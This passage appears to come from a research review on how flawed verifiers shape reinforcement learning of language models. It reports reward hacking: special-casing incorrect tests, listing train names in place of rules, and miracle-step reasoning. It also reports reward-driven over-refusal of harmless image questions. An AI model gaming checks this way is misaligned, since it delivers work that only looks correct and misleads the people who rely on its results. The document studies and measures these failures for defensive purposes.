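The boundary lies at 10,000 because 1 is 0.01% of 10,000. If a school buys 12 boxes of 1,500 pencils, the total is 18,000, and this verifier would also accept 18,001. The other three verifiers rejected every answer that was off by one.

The overall rate of 16% is the proportion of large answers in the test. The same verifier's rate for this error would be zero on a dataset of small sums and could approach 100% on a dataset of city populations.

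The audit involved no training, so the effect of this error on a policy is unknown. It is probably small, because the policy doesn't choose its questions and must do nearly all of the calculation correctly to get within 0.01% of the answer. Even a tolerance of 10%, in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, did not destroy the models' arithmetic, though it halted learning early.

### Human labels in four sciences

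*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgments as the ground truth. It has 3,989 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a long response from the open model QwQ-32B. Two annotators judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer, and a third person reviewed their decision. The annotators marked a response wrong if it derived the right result but stated a different final answer.

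The verifiers read the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens before giving a verdict. Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall but no false-positive rates. These can be estimated from the two figures, since 45% of the responses were correct:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier | 81.9% | 86.4% | about 22% |
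| xVerify-3B | 89.4% | 85.4% | about 7% |
| Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model | 91.1% | 93.7% | about 11% |

The verifier that failed in training also has the highest estimated rate of the three. But this test would not have revealed how it would fail, because all the responses were genuine attempts to answer, generated by QwQ-32B. The comparison favours xVerify somewhat, because Li and colleagues gave every model the prompt that xVerify's developers had written.

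Results varied a lot between subjects. xVerify-3B accepted 96% of correct answers in chemistry but only 57% in mathematics. In the test by Huang and colleagues, it accepted 78% of correct mathematical answers, even though that test contained only answers that the rules had rejected. Error rates for one judge on one set of questions may therefore be a poor guide to the rates for another judge or another set.

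### A leaky test suite for code

None of these mathematics studies isolates how the errors a real verifier accepts affect training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) does so for code, using MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes these tests will pass them every time. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem.

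Zhang trained one set of policies on the original "leaky" tests and another on the additional "hardened" tests. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems, the random seeds and the number of steps. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, which Zhang trained for 400 steps with five seeds per test suite. Zhang then repeated the procedure with two other models of similar size, from DeepSeek's coder series and Meta's Llama series.

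Zhang preregistered the study, which means committing to the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. The main predictions were:

- **Little harm:** leaky tests would cost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on new problems, and accepted errors would not become more common during training.
- **Predictable location:** a cheap audit before training would show which problems would produce accepted errors.
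- **Concentration:** accepted errors would make up a larger share of rewarded programs on the problems that the audit had flagged.

For the audit, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. A problem's leakiness is its accepted-error share before training, meaning the fraction of programs passing the original tests that fail the additional ones. The audit flagged 77 of the 250 problems.

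#### Effects on accuracy and reward

The leaky tests had little effect on average accuracy. On 292 new problems, which Zhang always scored with the additional tests, the policies trained on hardened tests were 0.20 points more accurate. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74 points, well inside the margin of 1.5 points. However, the leaky tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points.

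This result rules out a large loss, but the margin was generous given that both sets of policies gained only about two points over the untrained model, averaged across the new problems. A loss of 0.75 points, roughly the upper limit of the estimate, would be more than a third of that gain.

The audit predicted the location of the errors well. The correlation between a problem's leakiness and its accepted-error share during training was 0.80, and it barely changed after Zhang controlled for difficulty. The other models gave similar results:

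| | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra accepted-error share on flagged problems | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Accepted errors confirmed as wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

For Qwen, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged problems were accepted errors, compared with 2.1% on the other problems.

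#### Which of the rewarded programs were really wrong

The last row of the table shows how much the measured error rate depends on the judge. Some of the additional tests reject correct programs or use inputs that the problem doesn't allow. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 of Qwen's accepted errors under written rules, which a human signed off problem by problem. Only 1,342 were wrong code. The confirmed share fell from 69% under the first version of the rules to 60% and then 48% as Zhang found more cases where the tests were at fault. About 15% of rewarded programs were wrong according to the additional tests, but only about 7% were wrong under the final rules.

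Stronger language models could do some of this checking. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them and scored how likely each one was to be correct. Given one wrong and one correct program from the small DeepSeek policy, GPT-5.6 scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 90%. On programs it had written itself, DeepSeek-V4-Pro managed only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop suggests that a model may be a weak judge of a policy as capable as itself. It doesn't show that models are especially bad at judging their own work, because the two sets of programs differed.

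#### Why the errors did not spread

Qwen's accepted-error share stayed at about 15% throughout training. Llama's was also flat, and DeepSeek's fell slightly. Zhang then ran the DeepSeek and Llama policies for 800 steps, with a preregistered test for growth in the share, and found none in any of the 12 runs. This is fairly strong evidence against growth for DeepSeek. The test was less sensitive for Llama and would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

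Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes that the models already made and did not teach them new ones. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on 9 of the 11 problems where Zhang looked for them. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not learned to repeat one that passed. A search for known forms of cheating, such as tampering with the tests, found none.

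The errors survived because a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one in the same group. In about 12% of Qwen's groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to errors. The share of errors stayed stable, which matches the theory for patterned errors, whereas the share of random errors should have shrunk.

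Training with the leaky tests may have hurt performance on similar problems. Zhang found that 47 of the new problems were also leaky, and on these the Qwen policies trained with hardened tests scored 1.6 points higher. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, five problems accounted for 60% of the difference, and the difference was reversed for DeepSeek. The result justifies another experiment, but it is not evidence of harm.

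The study used only short programs and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. A larger policy, or one trained longer on more complicated tasks, might learn to exploit test suites that these models could not.

### Searching for errors before training

Zhang's audit finds the errors that a model already makes. Developers can also test the verifier with wrong answers they generate themselves, which software engineers call fuzzing. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a fuzzer for verifiers that check mathematical answers, code, and the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. The fuzzer alters answers in known ways, such as mentioning the right number but giving a different final answer. It then runs a lenient and a strict verifier on the same cases, and each case that only the lenient one accepts points to a possible bug.

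Most of the experiments used verifiers in which Ray had planted bugs. The lenient mathematics verifier, for example, accepted a response if the first number in it was correct. It passed 83% of the wrong answers, while the strict version passed none. When the checks were added one at a time, requiring a marked final answer cut the rate to 23%, checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

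Ray used a simple search program rather than training a language model. The program chose among answer templates, guided only by the verifier's reward. With the lenient mathematics verifier, its average reward reached 0.97, while only 15% of its answers satisfied the strict verifier. This shows that reward alone can lead a search to answers that exploit the verifier's bugs when those answers are already among the options. It does not show whether a policy would write such answers itself.

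Ray also ran the cases through three open-source checkers:

| Checker | Wrong cases accepted | Cases it could parse |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 90 of 100 |
| A final-answer checker based on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The two zeros mean different things. The SymPy checker could parse most of its cases and still accepted every correct answer. The jsonschema checker could not parse any of its cases, so its zero is not evidence that it would reject a well-formed command with the wrong content.

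Even when a result of zero false acceptances is informative, it covers only the cases in the test. Ray designed the strict verifiers to catch the planted bugs, so their perfect scores are unsurprising. Even if the 60 cases were a random sample of all wrong answers, a verifier that accepted none of them could still accept nearly 5% of wrong answers overall. They are not a random sample, and a policy in training will produce answers that nobody thought to include. A run with 64 questions per step, 16 responses per question and 500 steps generates 512,000 responses. A trick that the policy tries once in 10,000 responses would appear about 51 times.

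Huang and colleagues found that more than 99% of the answers math-verify accepted were correct, and the category audit found that it rejected every answer that was off by one. But Ray found that it accepted all ten responses in which the correct value appears in the text but not as a marked final answer. The results don't conflict, because each study tried different errors. Ray's result also depends on the rule that a final answer must be marked, and a developer without that rule might call those ten responses correct.

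### Rewards for answering questions about images

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a reward with a much larger flaw. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the response contained a refusal phrase:

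| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |

This check accepts any answer to a harmless question, however wrong. It also favours refusal when the policy is unsure. If p is the probability that a question is risky, refusing earns more reward on average when 6p > 3(1 − p), or p > 1/3. In the training set, 234 of 649 questions (36%) were risky, so a policy that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would earn more by refusing everything. A penalty of 0.01 per word also discouraged detailed answers.

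Yao and colleagues deliberately built this asymmetry into the reward, so the experiment falls between planted errors and errors in working verifiers. A larger model of the same family, Qwen3-VL-235B, provided the ground truth by comparing each response with a reference answer. It labeled responses as hacks if, for example, they refused a harmless question or ignored the image.

For the smallest model (2 billion parameters), the reward rose throughout training while the quality of responses fell. The judge scored responses almost a point lower on a ten-point scale than before reinforcement learning, and classified 42.6% of them as hacks. For the largest model (32 billion parameters), the share of hacks was 18.3%, but the judge still scored 54.9% of responses lower than before.

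Better checks helped, but adding more checks did not always help. Rewarding words that also appeared in the reference answer reduced the smallest model's hacks from 42.6% to 25.5%. When Yao and colleagues also rewarded naming things visible in the image and penalized unsupported words, hacks rose to 27.7%. The same happened at every model size. A policy can name an object from the picture without using it to answer the question.

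On a separate chart-reading task, a language model checked whether the response was consistent with the image, which reduced hacks from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. The comparison is weak because the task changed along with the verifier. The model that gave the reward was also the study's judge, so a policy might have learned to get higher scores from it without improving.

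The 42.6% figure is less certain than the decline in quality. Yao and colleagues do not report checking the judge against human labels, and the judge's definition of a hack includes responses that are merely too cautious. Still, the reward table makes excessive refusal likely, which is consistent with the judge's results.

### Which errors do damage

As in the experiments with added errors, a verifier's overall error rate did not predict whether it would harm training. About 15% of the programs that passed Zhang's leaky tests failed the additional ones, but training on them caused no measurable loss. Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifiers were wrong about fewer than 2% of the ordinary answers they accepted, yet training with one of them collapsed. The tasks and models differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

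It is more useful to know where the errors lie and whether the policy already makes them. Zhang's audit predicted which problems would produce accepted errors because it sampled the model's own mistakes. But with 16 programs for each of 250 problems, such an audit has only about a one-in-three chance of including a response that occurs once in 10,000 samples. It could easily have missed the lone bracket, which became common only after hundreds of iterations.

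The bracket also differs from Zhang's wrong programs in two ways that probably matter more than how common it was at first. First, it can be tried on any question, so each reward for it may make it more likely on all of them, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is useless for the next, and rewarding it teaches the policy little that it can use elsewhere. Second, the bracket replaces a solution. Zhang's programs were genuine attempts, and the updates that reinforced them may have reinforced correct programs too.

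Unneeded refusals are like the bracket in both respects. The models had also already learned to refuse, because about 12% of their earlier fine-tuning examples paired risky questions with refusals. An answer that is off by one requires almost all the work of a correct answer, so it seems less dangerous even though the verifier accepts it every time. No study has varied these properties separately in a working verifier, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

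Developers can look for both kinds of error by sampling the untrained model's responses and by attacking the verifier with invented ones, but neither method replaces checks during training. Huang and colleagues detected the collapse because they kept comparing the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's judgments of new responses from the policy long after the verifier had passed its classification test.

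## Audits of the reasoning that trained models write

GPT-4o caught the lone bracket by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. The same comparison would accept the pencil solution, in which two errors cancel out. Researchers have to examine the steps to find out how often trained models reach right answers through invalid reasoning.

### How audits judge reasoning, and how they err

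The most direct way to audit a model's reasoning is to have people read its solutions. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems and rewarded only its final answers. Four graders with training in advanced mathematics then read four of the model's solutions to each of 170 problems and marked those that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning.

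In one problem, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2, then reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of this, the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model mistook each of the three operations for a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right because two rounds return any point to its starting position.

A second model identified this pattern and solved the problem properly, but made an arithmetic slip while checking its result. The audit counted both solutions as flawed, although only the first reached its answer by luck. A high rate of flawed solutions can therefore reflect many harmless slips.

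Human grading is slow, so the researchers also used Gemini-2.5-Pro as a grader. They compared its verdicts with the human ones on 859 solutions that had reached the right answer:

| | Gemini: sound | Gemini: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: sound | 462 | 93 |
| Humans: flawed | 9 | 295 |

Gemini accepted only 3% of the solutions that human graders judged flawed, but it rejected 17% of those they judged sound. The paper says that Gemini makes very few false rejections, but the graders had judged almost a quarter of the solutions it rejected to be sound. Some of these may contain real errors that the graders overlooked.

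An audit that uses a model as the grader can catch more flawed chains by grading each one three times and approving it only if all three verdicts are favourable. If the grader wrongly approves a flawed chain 20% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chain passes all three checks 0.8% of the time. But repetition doesn't help if the grader misses the same flaw every time.

Graders can also use a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular problem. This makes their scores more specific, but graders may then penalise a valid method that the rubric's author did not foresee.

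Another kind of audit changes the reasoning text, for example by cutting it short, to see whether the model still gives the same answer. Such tests can show that the reasoning had little influence on the answer, but they don't check whether its steps are valid. A model that can answer the pencil problem without writing out any reasoning may still write correct steps.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

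Training on final answers might improve reasoning even though the verifier never looks at it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that it does under certain conditions. Suppose valid chains reach the right answer with probability α and invalid chains with probability β, and let v be the share of chains that are valid. With large groups, the average advantages under GRPO are

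valid chains: (1 − v)(α − β) ÷ σ

invalid chains: −v(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes valid chains more likely. The difference α − β is the index J of the answer check, with "correct" now meaning that the whole chain is valid.

The proof assumes that groups are large and that the rewards within them vary. Its main condition is that α exceeds β, which Wen and colleagues call the "Logic Prior". They expect it to hold because models learn a good deal of logic and general knowledge before reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that it can fail, for instance when a model's false belief happens to lead to right answers, and that training may then reinforce the belief.

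For example, suppose 30% of chains are valid, and valid chains succeed 90% of the time and invalid ones 20%. Valid chains then get an average advantage of about +1.0 and invalid chains about −0.4.

However, these averages can hide a successful shortcut. Suppose one-seventh of the invalid chains use a trick that always gives the right answer, and the rest succeed about 7% of the time. Invalid chains still succeed 20% of the time on average, so the theorem applies, but the trick has an advantage of +1.2, higher than that of valid reasoning.

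How the share of valid chains then changes depends on how training affects these success rates. If the rates stay fixed and training follows the natural gradient as in the earlier worked case, the share rises from 30% to about 64%, then falls as the trick displaces valid chains. By the time it falls, most invalid chains use the trick, so β has overtaken α. The theorem guarantees improvement only while its main condition holds, and training can break that condition.

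### Evidence that valid chains become more common

Wen and colleagues tested their theory with CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of Pass@K. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts at a question gets the right answer, and CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also valid. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which four have the right answer and one of those four has valid reasoning. Four attempts picked at random from the 16 have a 73% chance of including a right answer, but only a 25% chance of including one with valid reasoning.

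The distinction matters because Yue and colleagues (2025) had reported that untrained models catch up with trained ones on Pass@K as K grows. They suggested that RLVR only makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce. But an untrained model may also catch up by guessing. In one competition problem about a rhombus, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the shape was a square and put its centre in the wrong place, yet reached the right answer, 480.

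Wen's team compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version other researchers had trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. A smaller DeepSeek model graded each chain three times. The original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, even with 1,024 attempts.

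The advantage was smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. In a separate mathematics comparison, which started from a model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, RLVR brought no clear gain on CoT-Pass@K at large K.

To see when reasoning improved, Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and graded the chains at several stages. The share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the first training steps, as the theorem predicts. After 400 steps, the policy gave the right answer almost every time on most of the training questions it had fully learned, but the median share of valid chains among those right answers was only about 70%.

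This is the same kind of plateau as in the worked case with patterned errors. Once every answer in a group is right, training no longer favours the valid chains.

The flawed chains still had value as training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on chains from different stages of training, those from later stages generally produced better accuracy, even if the grader had found errors in them. An error in one step may leave much of the surrounding reasoning useful.

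### Right answers that do not follow from the steps

The human audit in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* shows what these flaws look like. It sorted them into six types:

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
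| Overgeneralisation | Tests three cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right value after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Under the audit's instructions, the pencil solution with two cancelling errors would fall in the last category. More than half of the cases are neglected preconditions, overgeneralisations or unverified assumptions. In these, the model often failed to justify a claim that was true for the given problem. These gaps in justification would lose marks in a proof, but they are less alarming than a coincidence or a miracle step.

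Miracle steps may occur when a model remembers an answer that it can't derive. The researchers made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the solutions with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. These results fit that explanation, but they don't rule out that the model guessed the answers to easy problems.

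The flaws greatly affect estimates of what the model can do with many attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model produced at least one solution that Gemini rated as sound for 26.7% of problems. The score based on answers alone was 31.2 percentage points higher. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

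Verified scores, which require valid reasoning, can also reward luck when a model makes enough attempts. If Gemini misses 3% of flawed solutions, and a model reaches the right answer through 20 independent flawed solutions, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will pass.

The researchers also tested models that were widely available in September 2025. They chose 32 questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning, and had people grade one response from each larger model:

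| Model | Right answers | Flawed among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 29 | 4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 26 | 11 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 |

These rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that invite flawed solutions. They also note that o4-mini's short answers left out steps, which made its reasoning hard to judge. The test shows that larger models can make the same kinds of mistake, but it doesn't show that RLVR caused those mistakes.

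### Rewards based on a rubric

To discourage flawed reasoning, the researchers replaced the outcome reward with a rubric reward. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. A rubric might require the solution to show that a denominator is not zero. Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those scores. They used this model to reward the policy.

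The rubric model detected flawed solutions better than a process reward model did, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.38. Of the solutions that reached the right answer and received full marks from the rubric model, 17.6% were still flawed.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* reports that, on AIME 2024, the policy trained on rubric rewards found a verified solution for 62.6% of problems in 1,024 attempts, up from 26.7% with outcome rewards. The gap between the score for answers alone and the verified score was 21.3 points with rubric rewards, down from 31.2 with outcome rewards. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

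The human labels suggest a smaller improvement. They cover four responses per question from each policy:

| Training reward | Right answers | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

The rubric policy produced more sound solutions but almost the same number of flawed ones. Its flaws may have been milder, since irrelevant errors became more common and miracle steps became rarer. But the 71% figure leaves out solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so it excludes the flaws that the reward could not detect and makes the rubric look more effective than it was.

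In this study, Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the reward model, and judged the final solutions. A policy might therefore learn to get higher scores from Gemini without reasoning any better. The human labels provide some reassurance, because Gemini missed only 1 of the rubric policy's 153 flawed solutions, compared with 8 of the other policy's 152.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

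A chain can be valid even if the model would have given the same answer without it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) used two tests to measure how much the answer depends on the chain.

The first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain of thought off at each token and makes the model answer immediately. It compares the probability that the model gives its original answer at each cut with the probability after the full chain, then averages the differences. CIR is zero if the reasoning never changes that probability.

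The second test, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), removes the stated answer from the chain and gives the rest to GPT-4o-mini, which answers once with the original question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers agree. A low score means the reasoning is too vague to determine an answer by itself. A high score is weaker evidence, because the chain may still contain errors or leave out steps.

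Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, with rewards for the final answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote the reasoning. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

They then trained the model to answer the same tasks without any reasoning. Where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model did about as well without reasoning, with final accuracy 5 points higher on average. On tasks with a high score on either test, training with reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. Low scores therefore seem to identify tasks on which the written reasoning doesn't help.

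One remedy was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model, without the final answers. The approximate scores after RLVR were:

| Examples of reasoning | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
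| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. The model could apparently use step-by-step reasoning on these tasks, but outcome rewards alone had not led it to do so.

The other remedy, which needs no examples, adds the CIR or SR score to the outcome reward during training. Rewarding either score generally raised the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. The policy could have raised SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also calculated a stricter score that removes paraphrases of the question, and that score rose too. But neither reward checks whether the steps are valid, and a policy might learn to raise CIR by delaying its answer.

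### Answers that come too early

The same idea can help detect shortcuts. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how soon a model commits to an answer. After each reasoning step, the method prompts the model to answer and calculates the entropy of its output probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours a few outputs. Consistently low entropy from the first steps suggests that the model is not working out its answer.

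They tested the method on models that had learned to exploit a hint hidden in the question or a bias in the verifier. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any number divisible by 5 as well as the correct answer. They compared the method with GPT-4o reading the chains, and with an earlier test by Wang, Joshi and colleagues that samples many early answers. The F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B were:

| Task and exploit | GPT-4o reads the chain | Many early answers | Entropy |
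|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, biased verifier | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, biased verifier | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Both tests of early answers did much better than the model that only read the text. On the mathematics problems, the entropy method was also about ten times as fast as sampling. However, it requires access to the model's output probabilities, which outside auditors may not have.

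These scores don't show how well the method would detect invalid reasoning behind a right answer. With the biased verifier, Zhang and colleagues define a shortcut as a response that that verifier accepts and the original verifier rejects, so its final answer is wrong. The method could also wrongly flag a response to an easy question that the model can answer immediately, and it could miss the pencil solution with two slips if the model settled on 120 only at the end.

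### Comparing the findings

The favourable and unfavourable audits conflict less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues found that reasoning improves during training, but on a typical fully learned question about 30% of right answers still have flawed chains. The human graders of Qwen3-4B's solutions put the share at 38%. The models, questions and standards differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both audits found many flaws after training. The human audit did not compare the model with its untrained version, so it doesn't show whether training improved or worsened the reasoning.

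The results on CIR concern a different property, but they help explain when the theorem fails to apply. If the answer does not depend on the chain, valid and invalid chains reach the right answer equally often. Then α equals β, both average advantages are zero, and outcome rewards do not directly favor valid reasoning. The answer was nearly independent of the chain on many of the tasks that Yu and colleagues studied. This is less likely on hard mathematics problems, where a model usually needs the working to find the answer.

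### Lists in place of rules

In the audits so far, the final answer was usually a number. When the answer is a rule, a verifier can accept a response that only looks like a rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the model sees eastbound and westbound trains and must write a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car."

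A simple verifier applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the resulting directions. It also accepts a response that just lists the correct direction of each train (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on), although such a list contains no rule. Some responses did this less obviously by naming individual cars, so that a train went east if it had car 0_1 or another named car.

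To catch these lists, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars after the model has answered, but leave their colours and other attributes unchanged. This breaks a list of the old names but not the rule about red cars. The test needs only the model's final output, so it also works on closed models. But it would still accept a response that listed each train by its particular combination of attributes instead of its name.

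They gave each model 1,000 puzzles and counted the responses that passed the simple check but failed after renaming:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral-3 | 0 |

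The paper concludes that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. No model trained without RLVR used them, but two of the OLMo models trained with it didn't either. GPT-5 nano accounts for almost three-quarters of the cases, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1 had more RLVR than OLMo-3, which suggests that longer training can introduce shortcuts, but 13 cases are not much evidence.

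On the 250 hardest puzzles, the simple verifier would have reversed the ranking of three models:

| Model | Solved with a rule | Passed by a shortcut | Score from the simple verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

Accepted errors can distort measurements of a model's abilities in other settings too. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. This difference comes from the scoring rule and doesn't show how the model learned to cheat.

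A training experiment provides better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier and the other with the renaming test. In the copy trained with the simple verifier, the rewards under both checks rose together until about step 250. The reward under the simple verifier then kept rising while the reward under the renaming test levelled off, and by the end the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained with the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero.

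Changing the verifier therefore removed the incentive to write lists. With the simple verifier, the model's ability to find real rules stopped improving but did not collapse, much like the plateaus in the arithmetic experiments. The result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, so other models might find shortcuts at a different stage of training or not at all.

### Honest answers with tainted reasoning

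Even a perfect check of the final output may not be enough, because training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it, which the researchers counted as a hack.

Researchers told a model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it wrote hacks 28% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model on only the honest solutions, with the instruction removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model wrote more hacks than before training. When they left the instruction in the training data, fine-tuning on the same honest solutions reduced hacking.

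The likely reason is that the reasoning still showed traces of the instruction. Half of the chains mentioned test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them, although the code that followed was honest. Without the instruction, the model learned to think about passing tests unprompted.

The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in, so the effect of removing it was not limited to the model that had written the solutions.

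The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on a small set of solutions, and the researchers say it almost certainly doesn't explain reward hacking in current frontier models. They did not train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning caused the increase.
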